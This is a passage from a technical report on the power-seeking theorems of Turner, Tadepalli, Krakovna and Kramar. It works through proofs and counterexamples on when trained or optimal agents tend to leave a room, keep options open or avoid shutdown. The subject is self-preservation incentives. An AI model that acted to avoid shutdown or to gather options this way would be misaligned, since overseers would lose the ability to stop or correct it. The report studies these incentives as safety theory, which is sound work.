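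Because of the inequalities, a goal that favours staying when judged by the final screen can favour leaving when judged by the agent's behaviour, but not the reverse. For example, suppose a goal makes the agent end on a stay screen with probability 0.6, but in a third of those cases the agent has left the room and come back. The probability that it never left is then only 0.4, so the agent tends to stay judged by its final screen but tends to leave judged by its behaviour (own example). Judging by behaviour therefore cannot raise the number of goals that favour staying or lower the number that favour leaving. By Corollary C.6, the agent tends to leave the room with at least the same strength n.

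This depends on counting ambiguous screens as stay screens. If they counted as leave screens, an agent could end on one without going through a door, so a tendency to end on leave screens would not imply a tendency to leave (own observation). The conclusion is also modest, because an agent counts as leaving if it has been outside the first room at any point in the 1,000 steps, even if it spends nearly all of them inside.

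### Four items instead of thousands of screens

Turner and Tadepalli say that a typical reward over screens would look like "random noise" to a human. Their second case therefore uses a feature map that counts the items shown in the inventory on the final screen:

feat(screen) = (keys, swords, torches, amulets).

The reward is feat · α, so a goal now consists of four numbers. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with the key or with nothing. For an agent that leaves, they argue that some route leads to each of the other items on its own, and some route leads to nothing. The feature totals are:

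- staying: (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0);
- leaving: at least (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0).

Swapping keys with any one of swords, torches, or amulets turns the first set into part of the second. Leaving therefore offers three copies of what staying offers. Proposition C.9 states that the agent tends to leave with strength 3, meaning at least 3/4 of each orbit weakly prefers leaving. This is the most that copies can guarantee with four features.

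In the rough model above, increasing the number of screens from 16,000 to 160,000 raises the strength from 7 to 79, but with item weights the strength stays at 3.

The result depends on which inventories the agent can reach. Turner and Tadepalli support their list with a map of the level and an assumption that the agent has enough time, but don't give a sequence of moves for each item. If 1,000 steps were too few to reach an amulet, there would be two copies and the strength would be 2.

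It also matters that the agent can finish with each item alone. Suppose it could get the amulet only by also keeping the sword, and the weights were 1, −2, −3 and −4 in some order. If the key has weight 1, the agent stays and keeps the key. If the sword or the torch has weight 1, the agent leaves. If the amulet has weight 1, the amulet and sword together have a total weight of at most −1, so the agent prefers to finish with nothing, which it can do whether it stays or leaves. Of the 24 orderings, 12 favour leaving, 6 favour staying and 6 tie, so the strength is only 2 (own count).

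### The proof and its missing case

The list of totals for leaving says "at least" because the agent may also be able to finish with combinations, such as a sword and a torch. Combinations can break a copy argument, as "sword and torch" did earlier when the agent couldn't get a key with a torch. The proof of Proposition C.9 avoids this problem by setting the combinations aside and adding them back later:

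1. By Lemma C.5, the probability of staying is at most the probability of ending on a stay screen. Such a screen shows either a key or an empty inventory.
2. For the screens with a key, reduce the menu to the four single items. This can't lower the key's share of the best options.
3. On the reduced menu, the three swaps give a tendency of strength 3 towards the other items. For the screens with an empty inventory, leaving is ahead too, because most of them are leave screens.
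4. Restore the options removed in step 2 and count them all on the side of leaving. This can't lower that side's share. By Lemma C.5, an agent that ends on a leave screen has left.

Lemma C.7 justifies the changes to the menu in steps 2 and 4. Counting the combinations as options for leaving is fair because an agent that stays can't have any of them. But step 2 also removes the empty inventory, which the agent can have without leaving.

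This is harmless if every weight is positive, because an empty inventory is then never best. But Proposition C.9 states the tendency for all weight vectors, while the printed proof concludes only with a statement about positive weights, and its steps fail for negative ones.

Suppose the weights are −2 for the key, −1 for the sword, −3 for the torch and −4 for the amulet, and that 90 per cent of the screens with an empty inventory are leave screens. The weights are all negative, so the agent wants to finish with an empty inventory. On the reduced menu the sword is the best of the four items, so the other items get a share of 1. Step 3 adds the probability that the agent ends on a leave screen with an empty inventory, which is 0.9. Step 4 then requires the sum, 1.9, to be at most a share of the best options, which can't exceed 1 (own arithmetic).

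A different argument shows that the proposition is still true for all weights if, for each of the four inventories on the list for leaving (nothing, a sword, a torch or an amulet), there are more leave screens with that inventory than there are stay screens altogether. Turner and Tadepalli say something similar about the empty inventory, that the vast majority of screens that show it require leaving. The argument has two cases (own derivation).

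If no weight is positive, an empty inventory is among the best. More leave screens are then tied for best than there are stay screens in total, so an agent that picks among the best screens at random is more likely to leave than to stay.

If at least one weight is positive, an empty inventory is not best, and the agent can favour staying only if the key alone is best. The key's weight must then be strictly higher than the other three, because if another item tied with it, that item's leave screens would outnumber the stay screens. Swapping the key's weight with another item's makes that item better than anything the agent can have by staying, so each goal that favours staying has three counterparts that favour leaving. Each counterpart has a different highest-weighted item, so no two swaps lead to the same goal, and the strength is 3. Combinations of items don't affect the argument, since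 extra options for leaving can't make staying better.

For goals without positive weights, this argument depends entirely on how the agent breaks ties. Such an agent does best by finishing with no items, which it can do by standing still. To leave the first room, it would have to pick up a key and then get rid of it. Under Turner and Tadepalli's rule it often does so anyway, because it chooses at random among the suitable final screens, and most of them are outside the first room. If it instead broke ties in favour of the shortest route, it would stay under all 24 orderings of four different negative weights. Across all weight vectors, there would then be no tendency of strength 3, or even of strength 1, to leave the room (own count).

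Equal weights cause a similar difficulty. If the agent can carry only one item and the weights are 1, 1, −1 and −1, the key ties with another item for the highest weight in half of the orderings. An agent that prefers the shortest route takes the key in those cases, so by this report's own count the orbit splits evenly between taking the key and not taking it. The claim is safest for positive weights that all differ, which Turner and Tadepalli assume when they discuss an agent that can explore only a few rooms.

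### How often each inventory is best

A share of every orbit is a worst case, so it is worth calculating what happens on average. Suppose the four weights are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and each is as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose also that the agent can finish with one item or nothing. All four weights are negative with probability 1/16, and then nothing is best. Otherwise the best choice is the item with the highest weight, which is equally likely to be any of the four. This gives the following shares (own arithmetic):

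- the key is best with probability 15/64, or about 23 per cent;
- another item is best with probability 45/64, or about 70 per cent;
- nothing is best with probability 4/64, or about 6 per cent.

An item other than the key is best exactly three times as often as the key is, as the strength of 3 suggests. How often the agent leaves also depends on what it does when no item is worth collecting. If it always stays in that case, it leaves with probability 45/64 and stays with probability 19/64, so the odds of leaving are about 2.4 to 1. If it always leaves, the odds are about 3.3 to 1.

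Now suppose the agent can finish with any combination of the four items, with at most one of each. There are 16 combinations, including the empty one. An agent that stays can finish with only the key or with nothing, so the other 14 combinations require leaving. The best combination contains exactly the items with positive weights. Each weight is positive with probability 1/2, so each combination is best with probability 1/16. Leaving is therefore strictly better with probability 14/16, and keeping only the key is best with probability 1/16 (own arithmetic).

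The odds have risen from 3:1 to 14:1, well above the most that four features can guarantee. They can exceed that maximum because the guarantee has to hold even in the least favourable orbit. The table sorts the weight vectors by their number of positive entries, which permutations don't change. The count is this report's own.

| Positive weights | Probability | What is best within such an orbit |
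|---|---|---|
| none | 1/16 | nothing, which the agent can have on either side |
| one | 4/16 | the key in 1/4 of cases, another item in 3/4 |
| two or more | 11/16 | a combination that requires leaving, in every case |

Only orbits with exactly one positive weight contain goals that favour staying. In those orbits, goals that favour leaving outnumber goals that favour staying by 3 to 1, so the strength over all weights is still 3. In most other orbits, every goal favours leaving.

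### When items add up

The last row of the table doesn't depend on any permutation. If every weight is positive and the agent can finish with both a key and a sword, that outcome is worth more than the key alone by exactly the weight of the sword. Leaving is therefore better under every positive weight vector, however small the sword's weight is and whether or not a designer could plausibly have swapped it with the key's (own derivation).

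Theorem 3.6 then holds trivially, as in the StarCraft II example. If any number of positive weight vectors were deleted from Θ, all the remaining positive ones would still favour leaving.

Turner and Tadepalli's example of an agent that can explore only three rooms beyond the first shows the same thing. If the agent stays in the first room, it can finish with a key or nothing. If it leaves, it can also finish with a sword, or with both. They apply the example to a learning algorithm and reason that if the agent stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two weights would make it leave. An agent that finds the best available inventory would leave without the swap if both weights are positive, because a sword and a key are then worth more than a key alone.

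Symmetry matters when the agent has to give up one item to get another. If it has room for only one item, or time to fetch only one, it stays whenever the key is worth the most. With four different positive weights, the key is worth the most in a quarter of the orderings, so the ratio of orderings that favor leaving to those that favor staying is again 3 to 1. If the agent has room for two items and can have a key and something else, leaving is better in every ordering (own count).

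Whether the agent can keep a key after leaving therefore matters. It needs a key to leave the first room. If opening the door uses up the key and no other key is within reach, an agent that leaves can collect swords, torches and amulets but no keys. With positive weights, leaving is then better only if the other three items together are worth more than the key. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, this is true in all 24 orderings, because even when the key is worth 4, the other items add up to 6. With weights of 10, 3, 2 and 1, the agent stays only when the key is worth 10, which is the case in 6 orderings. It leaves in the other 18, so the ratio is again 3 to 1.

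If the four weights are drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the probability that the key is worth more than the other three items combined is only 1/24, or about 4 per cent (own arithmetic). So even if the agent loses its key by leaving, leaving is better 23 times as often as staying. Most of that advantage comes from adding up the weights of the other items.

Turner and Tadepalli's definition counts only the items in the final inventory. A designer could avoid the issue by rewarding every item the agent has collected, even if it no longer has the item at the end. The agent would then keep credit for the key after using it on the door, and any item on the other side would make leaving better for all positive weights.

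When weights can be negative, adding up items is not always enough, because an agent that likes keys and dislikes everything else gains nothing from combining different items. Its behavior depends on exactly which inventories it can have after leaving. The table again assumes independent weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative (own arithmetic).

| What the agent can finish with after leaving | Leaving strictly better | Staying strictly better | Tie |
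|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, or one item other than a key | 45/64 | 15/64 | 4/64 |
| any combination except a key alone | 56/64 | 4/64 | 4/64 |
| any combination | 56/64 | 0 | 8/64 |
| any combination, or two keys | 60/64 | 0 | 4/64 |

In the third row, an agent that wants only a key can have it in the first room or elsewhere, so it has no reason to prefer either. This row may be closer to the actual game than the first row. Turner and Tadepalli say that the agent can have a sword and a key after exploring three more rooms, so it can evidently hold a key outside the first room. If it can do so without picking up a sword, every inventory it can have by staying is also available after leaving, so staying is never strictly better, whatever the weights.

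In the last row, that tie also disappears, because an agent that likes keys has to leave to get a second one. Ties remain only for agents that dislike all four items, because those agents can finish with no items wherever they are.

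## Observation histories, actions and hidden state

The analysis of Montezuma's Revenge bases the reward on the screen at step 1,000. That screen omits the earlier screens, the buttons the agent pressed and part of the game's state. A reward could depend on any of these, and the number of goals that favour keeping options open depends on which ones it includes.

### Observations as features of a hidden state

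The standard model of an agent that can't see the full state is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) uses a simple version, in which a map obs(s) assigns one observation to each state. Each observation is a one-hot feature of the hidden state, and the feature weights are the values of the observations, so states with the same observation always have the same reward.

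Such a map can merge states but can't split them. By a lemma in *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026), if the last observation depends only on the final state and the sensor's setting, and the setting follows a fixed schedule, the agent can't reach more last observations than final states. This limits the number of outcomes on each side, but the ratio between the sides can rise or fall.

Suppose a warehouse robot can end up switched off or running in one of two bays. If each of these three states has its own value, the tendency towards running has strength 2. If the two bays look the same to the robot's camera, a reward over images has only two values to permute, one for the black image when the robot is off and one for the image of a bay, so the tendency disappears. The same happens with features that record only whether an agent is dead or alive.

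Merging states into one observation can also create a tendency. Suppose the robot can end up running in either of two bays or switched off in either of two places. If the reward gives each state its own value, there are two outcomes on each side, so neither running nor being off has an advantage. But the robot's camera shows a different image in each bay while it is running and a black image wherever it is off. A reward over images therefore has two values for running and one for being off, and the tendency towards running has strength 2 (own examples).

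### Three kinds of history

Utility can also depend on more than one moment. Turner compares utilities over action-observation histories, which record everything the agent did and saw, with utilities over observation histories, which record only what it saw. He then compares both with rewards over single states or observations.

Suppose an agent has two buttons and makes ten presses. If it presses left first, it shuts down, and if it presses right first, it keeps running. While it runs, each later press turns the screen red (left) or green (right). After shutdown, the screen stays black whatever the agent presses. Nine presses remain after the first, so 2^9 = 512 sequences can follow either first press. The counts below are this report's own calculations.

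| What utility may depend on | Outcomes after shutdown | Outcomes while running | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| actions and observations | 512 | 512 | even split in every orbit |
| observations | 1 | 512 | strength 512 for running |
| last observation | 1 | 2 | strength 2 for running |

Counting is enough here because the environment is deterministic, so each policy leads to exactly one history, and because a permutation can swap any two histories. The guaranteed share of each orbit that weakly prefers running is 1/2 in the first row, 512/513 in the second and 2/3 in the third.

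The drop from 512 to 2 also occurs when the reward counts the earlier screens. Suppose each screen has a value and the agent adds up the values of all nine. While running, it does best by repeating whichever of red and green is worth more. Of the 512 running histories, only all-red and all-green can be uniquely best. The alternative is a history of nine black screens, so the ratio is again 2 to 1, with or without discounting (own derivation). Unlike a sum of screen values, a utility over histories can make a particular mixed sequence of reds and greens uniquely best.

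In Turner's own, much larger example, a webcam shows a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, and the agent flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, its later actions have no effect on what it sees. If it flips the second pixel instead, it can produce 10,000^49 = 10^196 different observation histories. The tendency to avoid the first pixel therefore has strength 10^196.

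The argument still works if the agent keeps some control. In a variation, an agent that flips the first pixel can flip only two of the pixels from then on. It can still produce 2^49 histories, or about 5.6 × 10^14, but the set of histories available if it doesn't flip the first pixel can hold about 1.8 × 10^181 separate copies of that smaller set (own arithmetic).

To compare histories with rewards over states, Turner shrinks the image to 2 by 2 pixels. An agent that keeps control can produce 4^49 observation histories, about 3 × 10^29. If only the final image counts, the agent has 8 possible outcomes, not the 16 Turner gives it. Every action flips one pixel, so the number of steps determines whether the number of white pixels is even or odd, and the agent can reach only half of the 16 images. An agent that lost control has one outcome, so the guaranteed share is 8/9 rather than Turner's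 16/17 (own derivation). This doesn't affect his point that the tendency is exponentially weaker for final images than for histories.

One of Turner's readers saw a parallel in an old experiment with chess programs. The programs looked a certain number of moves ahead and assigned random values to the positions they reached. Deeper search still consistently beat shallower search, because a move that leaves a player with more further moves leads to more positions, and one of them is more likely to have an extreme value. A program that looks only one move ahead compares a single position per move, so it doesn't favor moves that keep more options open. The reader likened this one-move search to utilities over action-observation histories, where every first action leads to the same number of histories.

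### Why counting actions evens the odds

Utilities over observation histories ignore actions, and rewards over the last observation also ignore earlier observations. Turner asks why ignoring actions creates a tendency when ignoring earlier observations weakens one. In the button example, this happens because the two steps merge different histories. Ignoring actions merges the 512 shutdown histories into one and leaves the running histories separate. Ignoring all but the last observation then merges the 512 running histories into two.

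Turner explains the even split in the first case with a swap. The swap pairs each shutdown history with the running history that has the same nine later presses, and exchanges their values. The highest value among shutdown histories becomes the highest among running histories, and vice versa, so every utility function that strictly favours shutdown has a partner that strictly favours running. Because applying the swap twice restores the original function, no two functions share a partner, and the two groups are equally large in every orbit.

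Now suppose utility must ignore actions. Let the history of nine black screens have value 10 and the 512 running histories have different values below 10, so that the agent shuts down. The swap would give every running history value 10 and give the 512 shutdown histories different values. But the agent sees nine black screens in every shutdown history, so a utility function over observations must assign them all the same value. The swapped function is therefore not in the plausible set Θ, and the argument for an even split fails.

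The class sizes lead to the same conclusion. When the feature map ignores actions, the 512 shutdown histories form one class and each running history forms its own. A permutation that commutes with this feature map must map each class onto a class of the same size, so it can't exchange the large class with a small one.

The failure of one balancing argument isn't enough to produce a tendency. One also has to permute the values of the screens rather than those of the histories. Suppose only one press follows the first, so there are two shutdown histories and two running ones. Let black be worth 3, red 2 and green 1. Over action-observation histories, the values are then 3 and 3 for shutdown, and 2 and 1 for running. These four values can be arranged in 12 ways. Only two arrangements give both shutdown histories the same value, as a utility that ignores actions must, and both favour shutdown.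 Permuting the values of the three screens gives six utility functions, four of which favour running (own count). The tendency appears because exchanging black with red gives both shutdown histories the value 2. No permutation of the four history values can do that, because 2 occurs only once among them.

The even split also depends on what happens after shutdown. In Turner's environments, the agent keeps acting, but its actions no longer affect what it sees, so the 512 shutdown histories differ only in presses that do nothing. If the record of actions stopped at shutdown, as it would for a robot without power, there would be one action-observation history for shutdown and 512 for running. Running would then have strength 512 even for utilities that can depend on actions (own count).

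Conversely, utilities over observation histories lose the tendency if the screen displays the last button pressed, even after shutdown, because each side then has 512 observation histories. Turner notes that one can rewrite any utility over actions and observations as a utility over observation histories by including the previous action in the next observation.

### A reward that can see actions

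Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for a typical utility function over action-observation histories looks like random twitching. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses an objection to coherence arguments that uses a similar example. A creature twitching on the ground maximises a utility function that equals 1 if it does exactly what it actually does in each situation and 0 otherwise. A situation here is the entire history of the world so far. Such a function exists for any behaviour, so maximising some utility function doesn't by itself imply a preference for staying in operation.

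A reader of Turner's post asked whether designers could therefore solve the problem by letting the reward depend on actions. The reader also pointed out that many utilities over action-observation histories ignore the actions, and that these should still favour keeping options open.

Allowing the reward to depend on actions adds possible goals but doesn't change the existing ones. In the button example, a utility function in the larger class has 1,024 independent values. If all of them were drawn at random, the agent would shut down half the time. A function that ignores actions must give the same value to all 512 shutdown histories, which independent draws from a continuous distribution almost never do. The even split in the larger class therefore implies nothing about functions that ignore actions, which still favour running by 512 to 1 (own derivation).

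A reward can also depend on actions and still give a robot an incentive to stay on. Suppose a robot earns 5 points per parcel and loses 0.1 for each motor command, and a delivery takes 20 commands. It gains 3 points per delivery, while a robot that is off gains nothing, so running is still better (own example). To make shutdown better, the designer would have to choose a suitable goal, for instance by adding a large reward for pressing the off button. A larger class of goals allows more such rewards, but someone still has to pick one.

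Turner thinks the shared incentives come from goals about future observations or states of the world. He contrasts these goals with approval-directed agency, a design approach that focuses on how the agent selects its actions.

### Large counts and simple goals

The strength of 512, or of 10^196, can be read in terms of probability. Turner suggests that AIXI (an idealised agent that plans ahead in an unknown environment) with a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than an optimal reinforcement learner with a random reward function. This reading assumes that every member of an orbit is equally likely. Turner told a reader that he used the uniform distribution only to illustrate how strong the tendency is, and that the orbit result is the central one.

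Other readers discussed what happens if simple goals are more likely than complicated ones. One standard way to express this is to halve a goal's probability for each additional bit in its shortest description. One reader argued that the tendency would survive, because one can describe a permuted goal as the original goal plus a permutation, which adds little length. Another objected that the description must also specify which permutation to use, and the first reader withdrew the claim.

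In the button example, a goal that favours shutdown has 512 counterparts that favour running. Picking one of them takes 9 bits, which reduces its probability by a factor of 2^9 = 512. The 512 counterparts together are then about as likely as the original goal, so this argument guarantees at best even odds. With 10^196 counterparts, picking one takes about 651 bits, which again cancels the gain from having more of them (own arithmetic). The guaranteed odds may be even lower, since the description also has to include enough of the environment to identify the permutations that work. Running could still be more likely than shutdown, because some counterparts may have much shorter descriptions, such as "nine red screens", but the size of the orbit doesn't show this.

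### Chance and hidden state

When the environment is random, the agent chooses between lotteries over observation histories. A copy has to match the probabilities as well as the number of outcomes. A reader gave Turner the example of one action that leads to two histories with probability 1/2 each and another that leads to three with probability 1/3 each. No permutation turns one lottery into the other, and Turner agreed that the result doesn't hold for all pairs of option sets in the random case.

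Hidden state can produce lotteries even if the agent knows exactly how the environment works. Suppose only one press follows the first, and a switch decides which button turns the screen red and which turns it green. The switch is equally likely to be in either position. An agent that can see it can get red or green for certain, and the tendency towards running has strength 2. If the agent can't see the switch, both buttons give red with probability 1/2 and green with probability 1/2. It can still end up with either of two screens, but it has only one lottery to choose. Running is now better than shutdown if the average of red and green is worth more than black, and the result varies from orbit to orbit (own counts):

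| Values to permute | Running strictly better | Shutdown strictly better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10, 8, 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

There is no tendency in either direction, because the first orbit favours running and the last favours shutdown. The result depends on how many lotteries the agent can choose from, not on how many screens it might see.

In many real cases, the agent has partial information. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more general POMDP in which each state produces observations with certain probabilities, as a noisy sensor would. Suppose a sensor shows the correct position of the switch 90 per cent of the time, so the agent can get its preferred colour with that probability. If the three values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, running is better with probability 63 per cent, compared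 with 67 per cent if the agent sees the switch and 50 per cent if it sees nothing.

But the guarantee fails even with a good sensor. With values of 10, 9.5 and 0, the agent shuts down when black is worth 9.5, since running is worth at most 0.9 × 10 = 9. It also shuts down when black is worth 10, so it shuts down under four of the six permutations (own arithmetic). As with discounting, a small mismatch rarely changes the best choice, but it is enough to prevent an exact copy.

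Two agents in the same environment can have different option sets if they differ in memory. An agent may choose its actions using only the latest observation, or using everything it has seen and done so far. Suppose the position of the switch appears on the screen before the first press and then vanishes. An agent with a memory can still choose between red and green, but an agent that responds only to the current screen can only get the even lottery, unless something on that screen reveals the position (own example).

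Hidden state thus restricts the agent's policies, while a reward over observations restricts its goals. Either can happen without the other. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), the agent's goals refer to the underlying states even when it can't observe them, so it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. In the warehouse example, a designer who tracks the robot by other means could reward it for parking in the first bay, even though the bays look identical on its camera. The two bays would then have separate values again. If the robot knows its starting point and its motors are reliable, it can choose either bay without seeing the difference, and the tendency towards running has strength 2 again (own example).

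### Infinitely many states

The examples so far have finitely many states and steps. Turner and Tadepalli point out that Theorem 3.6 doesn't assume a finite environment, but they don't see how to apply it to POMDPs with infinitely many states. They don't say where the difficulty lies. One problem Turner mentions is that an infinite option set may have no best option. For example, an agent might be able to get as close as it likes to a value of 1 without ever reaching it.

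A second problem is that the definition of a tendency compares the sizes of two groups within an orbit. If there are infinitely many outcomes to permute, both groups can be infinite, and "512 times as many" no longer has a clear meaning (own observation).

A reward with finitely many features avoids the second problem, because an orbit of k feature weights has at most k! members, however many hidden states there are. The first problem can be handled by comparing the least upper bounds of the values on each side, which exist whenever the feature totals are bounded. Suppose B's totals contain n copies of A's, as defined earlier. If A's bound is higher than B's under some weights, the i-th swap gives the i-th copy the bound that A had, while A and the other copies stay below it. The n swaps therefore produce n different sets of weights that favour B, so the tendency has strength n (own derivation).

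This covers the comparison of values, but an agent without a best option still needs a rule for choosing an action. The hardest step, showing that the copies exist, also remains. In a POMDP, each feature total is an average over everything the agent might not know, and a symmetry must still hold after that averaging.

Later work has mostly gone in other directions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* replaces the MDP with finite decision trees and lets utility depend on the final outcome. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next, extends readily to POMDPs if one measures influence on future observations. This describes the agent's control but doesn't prove how many goals favour having it. Thorstad (2026) lists three follow-ups to the 2021 theorem, the latest from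 2023, and still bases his discussion on the finite MDP. There still appears to be no power-seeking theorem for POMDPs with infinitely many states.

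## What the results say about trained agents

Most of the agents discussed so far know their options and choose among them by a fixed rule. A trained agent's behaviour comes from a learning process, which may never find the best option and may not produce an agent that pursues what the reward measures. Turner and colleagues left extending their results from optimal to learned policies for future work. The 2022 paper does part of this by applying its theorem to the training process as a whole.

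### Weights in, policies out

If the environment, learning algorithm and length of training are fixed, one can treat training as a function of the parameter θ, for instance the feature weights α. Its output is a probability distribution over policies, because training involves chance. Running those policies from the starting state gives the probabilities that the trained agent ends up in A and in B. Theorem 3.6 applies to these probabilities as it does to those of any other decision procedure.

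Turner and Tadepalli distinguish a retargetable training process from a trained policy that seeks power. The theorem requires only that permuting the weights changes the result of training in the right way, so the policy doesn't have to pursue the reward or anything else.

Turner and Tadepalli work this out in detail for one simple learner. It faces five levers, each with a fixed reward, and has 100 pulls. It usually pulls the lever with the highest estimated reward, but with probability ε it tries one of the others. After training it always pulls the lever with the best estimate. A is the first lever and B is the other four. One pull reveals a lever's reward, so the learner ends up pulling the best lever if it tried that lever at least once during training, which happens with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^100. They treat this probability as close to 1 and conclude that the tendency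 towards B has strength 4.

The bound is 92 per cent for ε = 0.1 but 22 per cent for ε = 0.01, and the conclusion can fail with so little exploration. Suppose all rewards are positive, and the learner starts with an estimate of 0 for every lever except the first, which it overestimates. At ε = 0.01, the probability that it still ranks the first lever highest after training is 78 per cent if one other lever gives a higher reward, 61 per cent if two do, 47 per cent if three do and 37 per cent if all four do. It is therefore more likely than not to rank the first lever highest in 72 of the 120 orderings of five different rewards. At ε = 0.1, this is true only in the 24 orderings where the first lever is the best (own arithmetic).

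Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that if a process approaches a limit with more training, and the limit has a tendency, then the process also has that tendency after some finite time. They expect this to hold under mild conditions, and some conditions are necessary. Suppose that after t steps a learner picks B only if B's weight exceeds A's by more than 1/t. In the limit, it picks whichever has the larger weight. But at every t, some pairs of weights are so close that it picks A whichever option has the larger weight. A finite training time is enough if there are finitely many plausible weight vectors and the limit never ties between A and B (own derivation).

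### DQN, Go-Explore and the first room

The paper's main example of a training process is again Montezuma's Revenge, with a fixed reward for each item the agent holds at the end. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero in this game under the usual rules. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key. Without the key it couldn't leave the room, and all the other items are outside. DQN would therefore have received zero reward throughout training, whatever the item weights. Training would have gone the same way for every α, so no permutation of α could have led DQN to leave the room.

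The inference from the score isn't certain, because an agent could find a few keys during training and still score zero afterwards. The conclusion also applies only to item weights. If the reward depended on where the agent stood in the first room, changing the weights might well have changed what DQN learned (own observations).

Their second algorithm is hypothetical. It can explore three more rooms, and it leaves the first room when the key and sword weights are swapped. The argument for this makes the strong assumption that the trained agent goes for the sword whenever the sword is worth more than the key. A learner that finds the key first and settles for it would stay in the first room whether the key and sword weights were 5 and 2 or 2 and 5, even if it had once seen the sword (my example). For the argument to hold, the agent must explore and also act on which item is worth more.

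Go-Explore, published in 2021, explores far more of the game. Turner and Tadepalli credit it with solving Montezuma's Revenge and expect it to be even more retargetable, because it can discover many inventories and remember how to reach them. They didn't test this by training it with different item weights. DQN's failure was already out of date when their paper appeared, and it doesn't show what later algorithms can learn.

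Turner and Tadepalli then speculate that impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can redirect them from one outcome to another. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 in the initial state and 0 everywhere else. Any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay put. If we move the reward to the end of the game, only an algorithm that explores well will learn something different. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli thought that training an agent to complete a task was not yet dangerous, because agents at the time could not learn action sequences complex enough to resist shutdown.

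The paper's prediction for advanced agents in the real world depends on two further guesses, which the paper labels as speculation. One is that a highly capable trained agent may pursue goals it represents internally. The other is that different reward settings would give it different internal goals.

### Reward and the goal an agent learns

According to a footnote in the 2022 paper, a trained agent's goal need not be its reward function, a point Turner has since emphasized much more. His argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Reward determines how the network changes during training, and the agent's goal depends on what those changes produce.

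Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button changes its network. Turner concludes that the robot may well leave the button alone, because training has strengthened its interest in rubbish rather than in the button, and pressing the button could turn it into a robot that no longer clears up rubbish.

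In May 2023 he added a note to his post on rewards over features. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but called the post practically irrelevant to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He wrote that he had confused utility with reward in the post, and that real policies are not optimal. He recommended the 2022 paper as more realistic about reward functions.

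Turner also conceded a point to an early critic of the theorems, who had called thinking about optimal policies misguided. The critic had argued that a network trained from scratch on a random reward would probably get stuck long before it had anything like goals. Networks might also be good at learning rules of conduct but bad at learning to plan for outcomes, in which case almost any reward could produce an agent without the usual instrumental goals. Turner now thinks the theorems are relevant to internal utility functions, defined over the concepts an agent plans with, rather than to optimal policies for a reward function.

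If so, the features in the theorems must be the agent's own. The feature map lists the properties the agent distinguishes in its model of the world, α holds the weights it gives those properties when planning, and the option sets contain the outcomes it believes it can bring about. The designer's features matter only through their effect on training.

The designer's features and the agent's can give very different counts. Suppose a designer rewards keys and swords separately, but the agent comes to value shiny objects, which include both. Swapping the designer's weights on keys and swords may leave the agent's goal unchanged. Conversely, a reward that records only whether the agent is dead or alive gives even odds, but an agent trained on it might come to value ten different activities that require being alive. If being dead had only one weight, the tendency to survive could have strength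 10 (own examples). This would still require closure, but the plausible set would now contain the weights that training could instil rather than those designers might write down.

Turner has since qualified his view for language models. They are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. He now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a system will pursue reward itself, but he still expects that ordinary training won't produce one that does so spontaneously. Some of his critics think that language models do pursue reward. If an agent does, the designer's features would again be the relevant ones, because the reward rule would determine which outcomes the agent prefers (own observation).

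### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar ask which goals remain possible after training. This partly answers Thorstad's complaint that the theorems ignore designers' choices, since training reflects those choices. However, Thorstad includes Krakovna and Kramar's result among the theorems he criticises.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, which they first describe as a set of favoured and disfavoured features of outcomes. For the proof they replace this with a reward function that gives each state its own number. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's actions in the training states are the best ones. They assume that training picks a member of this set uniformly at random. (This requires some upper limit on rewards, since no uniform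 distribution covers an unlimited range.)

The agent then finds itself in a state it never visited in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to states that are also new. No training state is reachable from here, and no reward is negative. A recurrent state is one that the agent can be certain of returning to again and again. Let V be the number of discounted visits it can make to such a state, where a visit on the next step counts as 1. The proof has four steps:

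1. Shutdown pays its reward once, while a recurrent state pays its reward V times. If V is above 1 and shutdown is still optimal, shutdown must have the higher reward.
2. Swap the two rewards. The recurrent state now pays the higher reward V times, and shutdown pays the lower one once, so the agent avoids shutdown.
3. The swap changes only the rewards of states that the agent never saw in training, so the new goal fits the training too.
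4. Each recurrent state with V above 1 provides a different swap. If there are n of them, the tendency to avoid shutdown has strength n.

A state where the agent can stay forever has V above 1 if the agent can reach it by the 22nd step at γ = 0.9, or by the 459th at γ = 0.99 (own arithmetic). If nine states meet this condition, the agent avoids shutdown for at least 90 per cent of each orbit. This share is also a probability because Krakovna and Kramar assume a uniform draw (own derivation).

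The signs of the rewards matter. If every state had a reward of −1, staying on forever at γ = 0.9 would give a return of −10 and shutting down would give −1, so the agent would choose shutdown. If all rewards are 0, the agent is indifferent and the swap changes nothing, so the proof has to exclude this case. It also matters that the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent in a terminal state receives that state's reward at every step, which would remove the advantage that recurrent states get from repetition (own observations).

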